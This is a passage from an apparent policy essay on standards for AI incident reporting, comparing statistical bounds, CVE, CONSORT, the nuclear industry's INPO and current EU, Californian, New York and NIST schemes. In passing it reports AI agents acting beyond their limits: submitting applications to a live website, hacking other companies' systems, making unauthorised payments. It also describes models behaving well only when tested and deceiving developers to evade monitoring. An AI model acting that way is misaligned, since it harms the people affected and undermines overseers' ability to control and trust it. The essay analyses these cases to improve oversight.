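If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula at 90% confidence and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to bound the rate at 5%. *Missing data as data* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the 95% bound at 3/*n* for *n* runs without a failure.

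A bound of 0.3% allows 3,000 failures in a million runs, which isn't very reassuring for a popular product. If five developers each do 1,000 runs and nobody sees a failure, pooling their results lowers the bound to about 0.06%. Pooling also makes it more likely that somebody sees a failure and can study it. If the true rate is 0.05%, one developer has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 runs, while five developers together have a 92% chance.

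However, the 0.06% is a bound on the average rate across the five developers. If one developer's model failed 0.3% of the time and the other four never failed, the average would still be 0.06%. Unless there is reason to think the models behave alike, each developer has shown no more about its own model than it had before pooling. Pooling is most informative when the developers test something they share, such as the same open model or monitoring software.

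Developers must also count the same thing. If one records every attempt to break a limit and another records only successful attempts, the sum of their totals is meaningless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the scoring rule determines what counts as an event, and therefore the rate, so a stricter judge finds a higher rate in the same transcripts.

"Run" also needs a definition. A developer that tries 200 tasks five times each has done 1,000 runs, but if the agent behaves identically each time it repeats a task, they provide only as much evidence as 200 runs, and the bound is 1.5%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them is a worse problem, because none of the five developers would find any failures, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help.

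Pooling isn't practical for the rarest failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen many times. Bounding that rate directly would take three billion runs without a failure. The paper proposes altering the model so it fails more often, then correcting mathematically for the change. This could reduce the need to share results, but the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original would.

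### Counts without a denominator

Evaluators know how many runs they did, but people who collect incident reports usually don't know how often the system had an opportunity to cause harm. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that without this figure, a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them twice as much or become better at noticing and reporting harm.

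For example, Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and nineteen in August. If it had worked on the practice form 100 times in May and 1,900 times in August, its failure rate would have been 1% in both months. If it had worked on the form 100 times each month, the rate would have risen from 1% to 19%. Only the second case would suggest that something about the model or the test had changed.

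Self-driving cars are an exception, as Santoro explains, because regulators can find out how many miles the vehicles drive and calculate crashes per million miles. Healthcare is harder because there are several reasonable denominators. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system for 5,000 clinical decisions across 1,000 patient visits, and the system produces 200,000 outputs and contributes to ten injuries. The injury rate is 1% per visit, 0.2% per decision or 0.005% per output. Developers of AI agents face the same choice between tasks, hours and actions. A developer that reported incidents per action would look much safer than one that reported them per task.

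How carefully people look for incidents also affects the count. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) warn that researchers who look carefully for side effects find more of them, and that different monitoring methods can make comparisons meaningless. A developer that reviews every agent transcript will probably report more incidents than one that waits for complaints, even if its agents are safer. A standard meant to make incident reports comparable therefore has to cover how much the agents were used and how incidents were detected, as well as the incidents themselves.

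Public archives can't supply these figures, and even their counts are hard to combine. In September 2024 the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents and AIAAIC held 1,009. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that AIAAIC's list included smog from a data centre's gas turbines, which no AI system had caused.

### Common names for software flaws

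Computer security had a similar problem in the 1990s. Every company that sold a vulnerability scanner had its own names for software flaws. If one scanner found 500 flaws and another found 700, a customer couldn't easily tell how many flaws both had found. In January 1999, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, proposed a shared list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*. The list, now known as CVE, launched that September with 321 entries.

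Each CVE entry originally had only a number, a short description and some references. It had no severity score or instructions for finding or fixing the flaw, so competing companies could adopt the numbers without changing their methods. The list now grows by tens of thousands of entries a year, and the US government uses CVE numbers in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This shows that the list is widely used and has some practical value, but not how much safer software became.

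CVE did not solve the denominator problem. In a 2013 talk, *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Brian Martin warned that vulnerability counts depend heavily on who looks for flaws, in which products, and how they record them. In 2024, for example, the Linux kernel's developers began assigning CVE numbers to a much wider range of bug fixes, and the kernel's yearly count rose from hundreds to thousands without a matching decline in the software's quality.

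Common names are also useful to AI researchers, because the same attack method can work on several companies' models. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts about a shared system for reporting AI flaws. The security professionals among them stressed that the system should be compatible with CVE.

### A checklist for clinical trials

The best measurements of what a reporting standard can do come from medicine. A fair clinical trial needs allocation concealment, which means the person enrolling patients can't know which treatment the next one will get. Otherwise doctors may steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. Kenneth Schulz and colleagues examined 250 trials in *Empirical Evidence of Bias* (1995) and found that those with unclear concealment exaggerated the effect of treatment by about 30%, measured by odds ratios. Reviewers who wanted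 to pool trials needed to know which ones had concealed allocation properly, but many reports left this out.

In 1996 a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. David Moher and colleagues compared trial reports from 1994 and 1998 in *Use of the CONSORT Statement and Quality of Reports of Randomized Trials* (2001). In three journals that adopted the checklist, the share of reports that were unclear about allocation concealment fell from 61% to 39%. The share also fell in a fourth journal that hadn't adopted it, so we can't attribute the whole decline to CONSORT.

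A larger review by Lucy Turner and colleagues, published by the Cochrane Collaboration in 2012, covered 50 evaluations and more than 16,000 trials. In journals that endorsed CONSORT, 45% of trial reports described concealment adequately, compared with 22% in journals that didn't. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, although only five differences were statistically significant. Few of the evaluations allowed for other differences between the journals, and better journals may have been more likely to endorse the checklist.

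The checklist probably improved reporting, but after more than a decade, over half the trials in endorsing journals still left out or poorly described a basic safeguard. The studies also measured only whether authors described their procedures, not whether they followed them.

Journal editors could enforce CONSORT by refusing to publish incomplete reports. AI reporting mostly lacks this check because developers publish their own model reports. The people who run benchmarks have some of the same power as editors, since they decide what appears on their leaderboards. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, urges them to require the harness version, test environment and dataset version with every submission.

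### Could an early standard preserve bad measures?

AI tests go out of date quickly, so a standard adopted too early could force developers to keep reporting numbers that no longer mean much. The network effects that help a standard spread would also make it hard to abandon. If a rule in early 2026 had required every developer to publish a METR time horizon, OpenAI would have had to choose among three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR itself didn't trust.

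One reply is that a standard can specify what developers disclose without prescribing how they test. Under CONSORT, researchers should describe how they concealed allocation, but they can choose the method. Similarly, a standard for model reports could require developers to state the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, whatever test they used. The format from Batzner and colleagues works this way. It accepts incomplete records, keeps conflicting scores side by side, and allows new fields without changes to old entries.

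This reply works for misleading comparisons, because readers can see that two scores came from different conditions, but it doesn't fully work for pooling results. If five developers each disclose a different definition of failure, their results still can't be added together.

There are two partial remedies. One is to report a result under a common reference condition alongside a result under conditions the developer prefers, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. The other is to keep the transcripts of individual runs so they can be rescored when definitions change. METR could calculate three time horizons instead of just one because it still had the individual attempts, not only an average score.

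### What the technical explanation predicts

If the technical explanation is right, researchers, evaluators and benchmark operators would act first, when results conflict or can't be combined. They wouldn't need a scandal, a new customer or a new regulator. CVE, CONSORT and the shared format for test results all started this way. The technical explanation accounts less well for adoption, because researchers can propose a standard but usually can't make developers use it.

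Definitions and test conditions should converge before report layouts do, because software that can rearrange fields still can't recover a fact nobody recorded. Reporting thresholds should be low and include near misses, because small failures happen more often and researchers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. Reports should also include how much people used the system. Short reporting deadlines would matter less than complete records, except where delay destroys evidence.

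Researchers need bad results and tests that found nothing as much as they need good results, because a pool of only flattering results gives the wrong rate of problems. But that need gives developers little reason to publish results that could hurt them. Developers who mainly want to learn from each other would therefore probably share more if they could do so confidentially or without naming companies. A safe harbour would probably help too, as long as it didn't let them leave out technical details.

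If the technical explanation is right, developers will accept any outside check that lets someone else repeat or rescore a result. They would give access to the model, the test conditions and the transcripts to people with the skill to use them, including researchers at rival companies. Whether these people can rerun the test would matter more than who pays them. Developers would have no technical reason to welcome an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

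## The autonomy explanation: standards as a response to outside distrust

The autonomy explanation is that developers accept standard reports because of distrust from outsiders. Researchers who know and trust each other can share results without agreeing on a form, but outsiders who don't trust those researchers want a rule they can hold them to.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that public officials rely so much on numbers and fixed procedures more because of political pressure than because those methods had worked in the natural sciences. Trusted experts can defend a decision as a matter of judgement, but experts whom outsiders distrust have to show that they followed a rule, because a decision made by rule at least looks fair and impersonal. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, draws attention to Porter's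 last chapter, on high-energy physicists. Members of that community know whose results to believe, so refereed publication and other formal checks are secondary.

### Actuaries, accountants and engineers

Porter's clearest example of successful resistance is the Victorian actuaries, who worked out whether life insurers had enough money to pay future claims. A life insurer collects premiums for decades before it pays most of its claims, so a fraudulent insurer can appear solvent for years. In 1853, after several scandals, a parliamentary committee considered whether insurers should publish standard accounts. The actuaries replied that no rule could replace the judgement of an experienced man who knew the company. According to Issues in Science and Technology, they also argued that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily, and proposed private, informal understandings instead.

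The actuaries mostly got their way. Parliament finally required standard accounts in 1870, after a large insurer collapsed. Companies had to state which mortality table and interest rate they had used, but actuaries could still choose both. The profession kept much of this freedom until another insurer, Equitable Life, came close to collapse in 2000. The *Morris Review* (2005), the official inquiry that followed, criticised actuaries for being insular and giving advice that lacked transparency. In 2006 an outside board took over writing their technical standards.

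American accountants came under similar pressure in the twentieth century and yielded to it, as Rob Hagendijk points out in a review essay on Porter's book. After the 1929 crash, Congress gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission the power to set accounting rules for listed companies. The accountants' own institute began issuing rules in the late 1930s, and the commission mostly accepted them. Individual accountants lost some freedom to decide how to present a company's profits, but the profession kept control of the rules.

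The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours, lost more. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Congress then ordered studies of all the major river basins in 1927 and required a formal comparison of costs and benefits for flood control in 1936, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004).

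Around 1940, railways and utility companies began to attack the Corps' figures. The Corps also quarrelled with other agencies, especially the Bureau of Reclamation, which built dams for irrigation. The Bureau's calculations favoured irrigation, just as the Corps' favoured flood control. When the agencies failed to negotiate common methods, they turned to economic theory to justify their existing ones. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers were using cost-benefit analysis before economists got involved, which suggests that officials didn't simply borrow the idea from academics.

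French state engineers also came under pressure to turn their judgements into fixed rules, but they resisted. Porter's explanation, as Hagendijk summarizes it, is that they were a professional elite with a secure place in a centralized state. The comparison is useful because the two organisations had a lot in common. Shallat, in *Science and the Grand Design*, traces the idea of an American engineer corps back to Louis XIV's government engineers. If technical need alone produced standard methods, the French engineers should have adopted them too.

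Porter's argument can easily become circular. If we call the French engineers trusted because they kept their discretion, we can't then use that trust to explain why they kept it. For AI, we need evidence of distrust other than the standard itself, such as hearings, bills or lawsuits that came before it.

### Imposed and pre-emptive standards

Porter's cases include two kinds of response to distrust. Congress imposed cost-benefit analysis on the Corps, which then had to justify decisions it used to make freely. A standard imposed this way should follow a failure or an attack and cover the decisions that outsiders distrust most. American accountants wrote rules before the government did, and so kept as much discretion as they could. A pre-emptive standard like theirs should appear when a law looks likely and leave the most valuable decisions with the experts.

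Pre-emption has a free-rider problem when the experts work for rival companies. Suppose a new law would cost each of six developers $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing. If all six adopt their own standard, at $10 million each, the chance drops to 30%. Each developer then spends $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. But if each adoption accounts for a sixth of the drop, a developer's own adoption saves it only about $3.3 million, so each developer would rather leave adoption to the other five. A $2 million standard would be worth adopting even if no other developer did. Pre-emption should therefore produce cheap standards unless something punishes the companies that stay out.

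### How the nuclear industry policed itself

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and share the lessons of failures. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* that safety practices had been appalling before the accident, and he credited INPO with a large part in the improvement that followed.

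Each company depended on the others' safety because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Jack Devanney, who admires INPO and thinks little of the federal regulator, explains that a federal liability law had also made the plants each other's insurers, so they would share the cost of an accident. No law created INPO, and membership is in theory voluntary, but a plant that refused its inspections would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Many of the inspectors had run plants themselves and knew where to look for problems.

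INPO's influence still depended partly on the regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

INPO also delayed at least one regulation. A 1982 law told the NRC to set training requirements for plant staff, but in 1985 the commission chose to rely on INPO's training programme instead. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this didn't satisfy the law, and the NRC issued a binding rule in 1993. The NRC did add many requirements on other matters after Three Mile Island.

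This makes it hard to say how much INPO achieved. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits whatever safety culture the industry had to stricter regulation and to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. But POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a government watchdog group, charged that the regulator, the NRC, had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. INPO and the NRC worked on the same plants at the same time and later jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), so nobody can neatly separate their effects.

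The public couldn't check INPO's reports either. INPO circulated accounts of significant events among its members and gave copies to the NRC on condition that they stay confidential. A public-interest group sued for access, but in 1992 an appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Confidentiality probably let plant operators be franker with each other, but it meant outsiders had to trust the industry's account.

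### Imitation, decoupling and audit as ritual

A company may also adopt a standard because respected companies have it. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because they imitate each other, especially when nobody knows what works. They also pointed to pressure from governments and others an organisation depends on, and to the habits that professionals take from job to job.

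AI developers' safety frameworks, which describe how a company will handle dangerous abilities in its models, look like a case of this. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Nobody could yet show that such a document prevented accidents. But imitation wasn't the only cause, because at a summit in Seoul later in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks.

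A company can copy a document without doing the work behind it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, but that following those procedures closely would often disrupt the work. Organisations therefore let their practice differ from their formal procedures and avoid close inspection, which would reveal the difference.

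The Corps of Engineers gives some idea of how far decoupling can go. In 2000 the Army's inspector general found that Corps officials had manipulated a study to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi. Downsizing Government's *Cutting the Army Corps of Engineers*, which argues for a smaller federal government, accuses the agency of a history of distorted analyses. Professional Mariner reports on a study by researchers in Texas, who found that the way the Corps presents costs and benefits makes it almost impossible to judge whether a navigation project deserves funding. A foundation with an interest in waterways released that study. Still, the rules seem to have had some effect. *The Political Economy of Pork* compared proposed Corps projects with funding decisions and found that politicians' influence was costly, but that economic efficiency also played a prominent role.

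Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why auditors may miss this kind of gap. Auditors can rarely examine everything an organisation does, so they usually examine its system of internal controls. A hospital might pass because it has a procedure for reviewing mistakes, even if the reviews change nothing. Power called such audits rituals of verification, because they can reassure outsiders without giving them much information about the work.

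A witness told a House of Commons committee that financial auditors couldn't possibly be fully independent, because they judge statements by the people with the most influence over their appointment, pay and dismissal. The journalist Ian Fraser quotes a critic who said that many banks had collapsed within days of getting a clean bill of health from their auditors. Distrust then spread to the auditors. *Can Audit (Still) Be Trusted?* (Mueller, Carter and Whittle, 2015) studies how the heads of Britain's four largest audit firms defended themselves before a House of Lords committee after the financial crisis. *Audit firm executives under pressure* examines a later Commons hearing, where audit leaders resisted reform. If Porter is right, suspicion should push auditors towards fixed rules too, and those rules may then make their work more ritualistic.

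### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Five days earlier, the White House had published voluntary commitments from leading developers, including one to set up or join such a forum. The timing fits reasonably well with an attempt to pre-empt regulation, though the government had asked for the forum.

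The forum runs a channel through which developers share information about risks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, lists what the channel covers: exploitable flaws in models, threats of theft or tampering, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The slides distinguish this sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, in which companies formally notify an authority. According to the slides, the forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

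They also warn against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Both warnings have good technical reasons, since engineers will share less if every message might become a legal notice, and a rushed report may be wrong. But sharing on these terms also lets developers decide what outsiders learn. INPO similarly combined frankness among members with secrecy towards the public.

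The forum's categories don't clearly cover a control incident. When Anthropic's model submitted visa applications to the live website, nobody had exploited a flaw, tried to steal the model or discovered a dangerous new ability. Developers could perhaps stretch the first of these categories to include this. But if distrust had shaped the scheme directly, unwanted behaviour by agents should have had its own category, at least once outsiders began to worry about it. The forum also has no equivalent of INPO's inspections or its influence over members' insurance. The forum makes sense as a channel for learning, and the technical explanation accounts for it at least as well as distrust does.

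### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a better test of this explanation because outside distrust was documented before the companies signed it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The Hugging Face breach followed in July, and the companies signed the accord on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

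The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page accord at length. Each company promises controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, and an external auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently. Both report to a committee of independent board members. The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

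The accord leaves most of the important decisions with the companies, as we would expect of a pre-emptive standard. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them or send them to the government. The accord also closely fits Power's description of audit, because the auditor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

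On 3 December the signatories and the administration set dates for these steps. CNA reports that, besides hiring auditors, the companies would announce by 31 December how they would implement the controls, and that each would "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the end of January. The minimum internal standards are also due then, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist.

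The companies' last milestone falls on 31 January, one day before Trump's AI task force is due to send him its recommendations. The task force was created on 4 October with a 120-day deadline and is considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). This timing would suit any companies that hoped to avoid a mandatory rule. But the administration helped to set the dates and may simply have wanted to see results before the task force reported.

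The accord only partly solves the free-rider problem. A president who gathers the companies and asks them all to sign makes refusal conspicuous. The disclosed cases of agents hacking other companies came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed too, as they might if they expected to suffer for a rival's failures. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing. They didn't risk losing their insurance, as a nuclear plant would if it left INPO.

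OpenAI's request for federal rules can fit the idea of pre-emption. A company would have little reason to propose rules unless it expected them anyway, in which case it would want to help write them, as the American accountants did. In early June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a national framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint appeared the day after an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. The blueprint also treats developers' existing voluntary commitments as building blocks for the framework, which would keep the cost of complying low.

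### Are AI developers a profession?

AI developers have no equivalent of the institute that examined new Victorian actuaries and spoke for its members. They are rival companies whose engineers need no licence, and no professional body can bar those engineers from practising. Porter's argument doesn't strictly depend on such institutions, since the Corps was a government agency. But it does depend on a group whose judgement outsiders once accepted and whose members can give up discretion together.

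AI companies don't fit the first condition well. Outsiders left them alone mainly because the technology was new and few people understood it, whereas the Corps had a reputation that went back generations. AI companies are also rich and well connected in Washington, so they can be widely distrusted and still powerful enough to resist imposed rules. Porter's contrast between secure and vulnerable experts doesn't really cover that combination.

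It is also unclear whose autonomy is at stake. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, some of the company's own experts had little autonomy to lose. A fixed rule could even have strengthened their position, because it is harder for an executive to overrule a required test than a colleague's opinion. Safety researchers might therefore welcome standards that reduce their company's discretion.

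### Could any timing refute the argument?

Distrust can explain a standard whether it comes after a scandal, as something imposed, or before one, as pre-emption. The NIST workshop in May 2026 took place before the Hugging Face breach, which seemed to count against the distrust explanation. But the workshop also came nine days after Axios reported the White House's plans, so someone determined to save the explanation could say that developers saw regulation coming.

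Timing can help test this explanation if we identify the threat in advance and see what happens to reporting when it recedes. Trump began his term in January 2025 with a promise to free AI from government constraints. That spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a model report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Developers who report mainly to calm the government might well behave this way, but so might companies rushing to beat their competitors, and two releases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

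Early 2027 should provide a better test. If the task force recommends no new duties and Congress loses interest, companies that signed only to prevent regulation should let their audits lapse or become a formality. If they keep paying for demanding audits anyway, distrust isn't the main reason, unless customers or state legislators have started pressuring them instead. The explanation also predicts that companies under investigation will adopt stricter rules than equally large companies that have stayed out of trouble.

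### What distrust should produce

If outsiders impose standards, we would expect legislators, prosecutors or agencies that have suffered harm to act first, soon after a public failure. If developers are trying to prevent regulation, we would expect them to act together when a bill or an executive order looks likely. In both cases, activity should slow when public attention moves elsewhere.

If the autonomy explanation is right, imposed standards are likely to concentrate on thresholds and reporting deadlines, because outsiders who distrust a company want to decide what it must disclose and when. Developers who write their own standards are likely to agree first on visible things such as headings, committees and auditors, while leaving thresholds vague and keeping the supporting evidence inside the company.

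If the autonomy explanation is right, developers will probably share damaging information with each other sooner than with the public, and interpret any legal duty to report narrowly. A company may still report candidly in public if it thinks it will otherwise lose more control, for example because an affected agency already has the records. Whether a safe harbour encourages reporting will probably depend less on the fines it prevents than on whether developers believe a report will lead to new restrictions.

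If the autonomy explanation is right, we should expect developers to accept as much outside checking as it takes to prevent state intervention, preferably from an auditor they choose or from people in their own industry. We should expect them to resist checks that let an outsider delay a release. We should also expect outsiders who remain suspicious to eventually demand checks on the auditors, which state audit laws are one way to impose.

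## Incident-report formats compared

By late 2026, there were at least seven schemes for reporting AI incidents. Three are laws: Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign the code can use it to show they meet a separate binding duty in the AI Act. The OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Common Incident Expression, from the European standards body ETSI, are technical standards. The newest scheme, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

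| Scheme | Event covered | Threshold | Clock | Recipient | Fields | Near misses | Publicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD framework | AI incident | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | Adopter decides | 29 criteria, 7 mandatory | Separate term, "hazard" | Adopter decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Draft template: provider, system, incident, likely cause, corrective action | No | No duty to publish |
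| EU code, Commitment 9 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nine items, from dates to root cause | Only as background to a serious incident | No duty to publish |
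| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reason it qualifies, plain description, whether internal use was involved | Only some deception | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary |
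| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Same as California | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | Same as California | Yearly report by the office |
| ETSI expression | AI incident | No duty to report | None | Whoever exchanges records | Structured description | No duty to report | User decides |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | SI control incident | Significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits | No fixed limit | Affected parties, government and the public | Unsanctioned actions and their explanation | Yes | Where appropriate |

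### Europe's two channels

Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days from when it, or in some cases the customer using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

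The AI Act's deadlines seem to come from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. In the AI Act, the two-day limit instead covers widespread infringements and incidents involving critical infrastructure.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, left these deadlines unchanged but may have delayed their effect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems now start later. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, listed in Annex I. The test for whether a system is high-risk is in the same chapter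 as the postponed requirements. A provider could therefore make what looks like a fairly strong argument that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027.

Under Article 75(1a), a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model now reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. OpenAI and Anthropic sell products built on their own models, so they would mostly report to that office.

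The form for high-risk systems predates these changes. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025 and still gives August 2026 as the starting date. It asked in particular for examples of how the new duty would interact with other reporting rules, which matters because medical device rules might already cover a hospital's AI system.

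Commitment 9 has a separate legal basis, so the delay doesn't affect it. The commitment spells out the duty in Article 55 of the Act to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The table lists the time limits for signatories. Developers that didn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must work out for themselves what counts as undue delay.

Pustozerova and colleagues call Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. It asks for nine things:

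- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model
- the available material on the model's involvement
- the developer's response
- what the developer recommends that authorities do
- the root cause, including any safeguards that failed
- related patterns from monitoring, which may include data on near misses

After the first report, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches is unusual because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list such breaches. A developer whose agent broke into another company's network would have to report under the code even if nobody yet knew what harm it had done.

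### California and New York

California's law describes four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the second is loss of control over a model, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

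Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. It is also California's closest equivalent to a control incident, but it covers only deception aimed at the developer. A model that lied to a government office but left its developer an accurate record of the lie would probably fall outside it.

California requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Unlike Commitment 9, it doesn't require a root cause or a plan to prevent a repeat, so a developer could comply fully with a one-page report that teaches other developers very little.

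New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same limit that the EU's data protection law sets for data breaches. The 72 hours start when the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a developer can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision about what the event was. California's limit starts at discovery, which may be nearly the same in practice, though the law leaves room to dispute when a developer discovered an incident that had been in a log for months.

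California's law also provides a way to avoid duplicate reports. The state's emergency office may accept as a substitute any federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. The developer then files federally and tells California it is doing so. No federal document seems to qualify yet. The October guidance covers many more events than California's law, but it has no fixed deadline and is voluntary.

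### How near misses dropped out of the laws

The first drafts of the main laws covered more events than the final versions. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined serious incidents to include those that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, as well as those that did. The final Act covers only incidents that do lead to serious harm.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Its examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of model weights and a critical failure of controls. The governor negotiated a switch to California's definition before the law reached its final form in 2026.

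This made the two states' laws more alike, but neither state will receive reports of most events that could have warned it of a disaster. Developers that operate in both states save some legal work. Researchers who want to study small failures would be better off if the states had set different thresholds and at least one collected reports of those failures.

### What counts as a control incident

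According to National Law Review, the agencies compare their definition of a control incident with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, for example if an AI agent compromises another company's network without being instructed to.

The definition covers more than computer security. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments, all without authorization. An unwanted but harmless email from an agent to a stranger might qualify, depending on what the agent's operator had allowed and whether the action was "significant".

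Suppose an agent that manages a company's invoices pays $5,000 to an unknown account. If a criminal hid an instruction in one of the invoices, the agencies would count the payment as instructed, and the company would have an ordinary security incident. If the agent decided by itself that the payment would help it finish its task, the payment would be a control incident. The company may need days to find out which happened, and until then it can't be sure which kind of report to write. Pustozerova and colleagues study the cases that the agencies exclude, in which attackers compromise an agent, and point out that reports of these cases need more information about the attacker.

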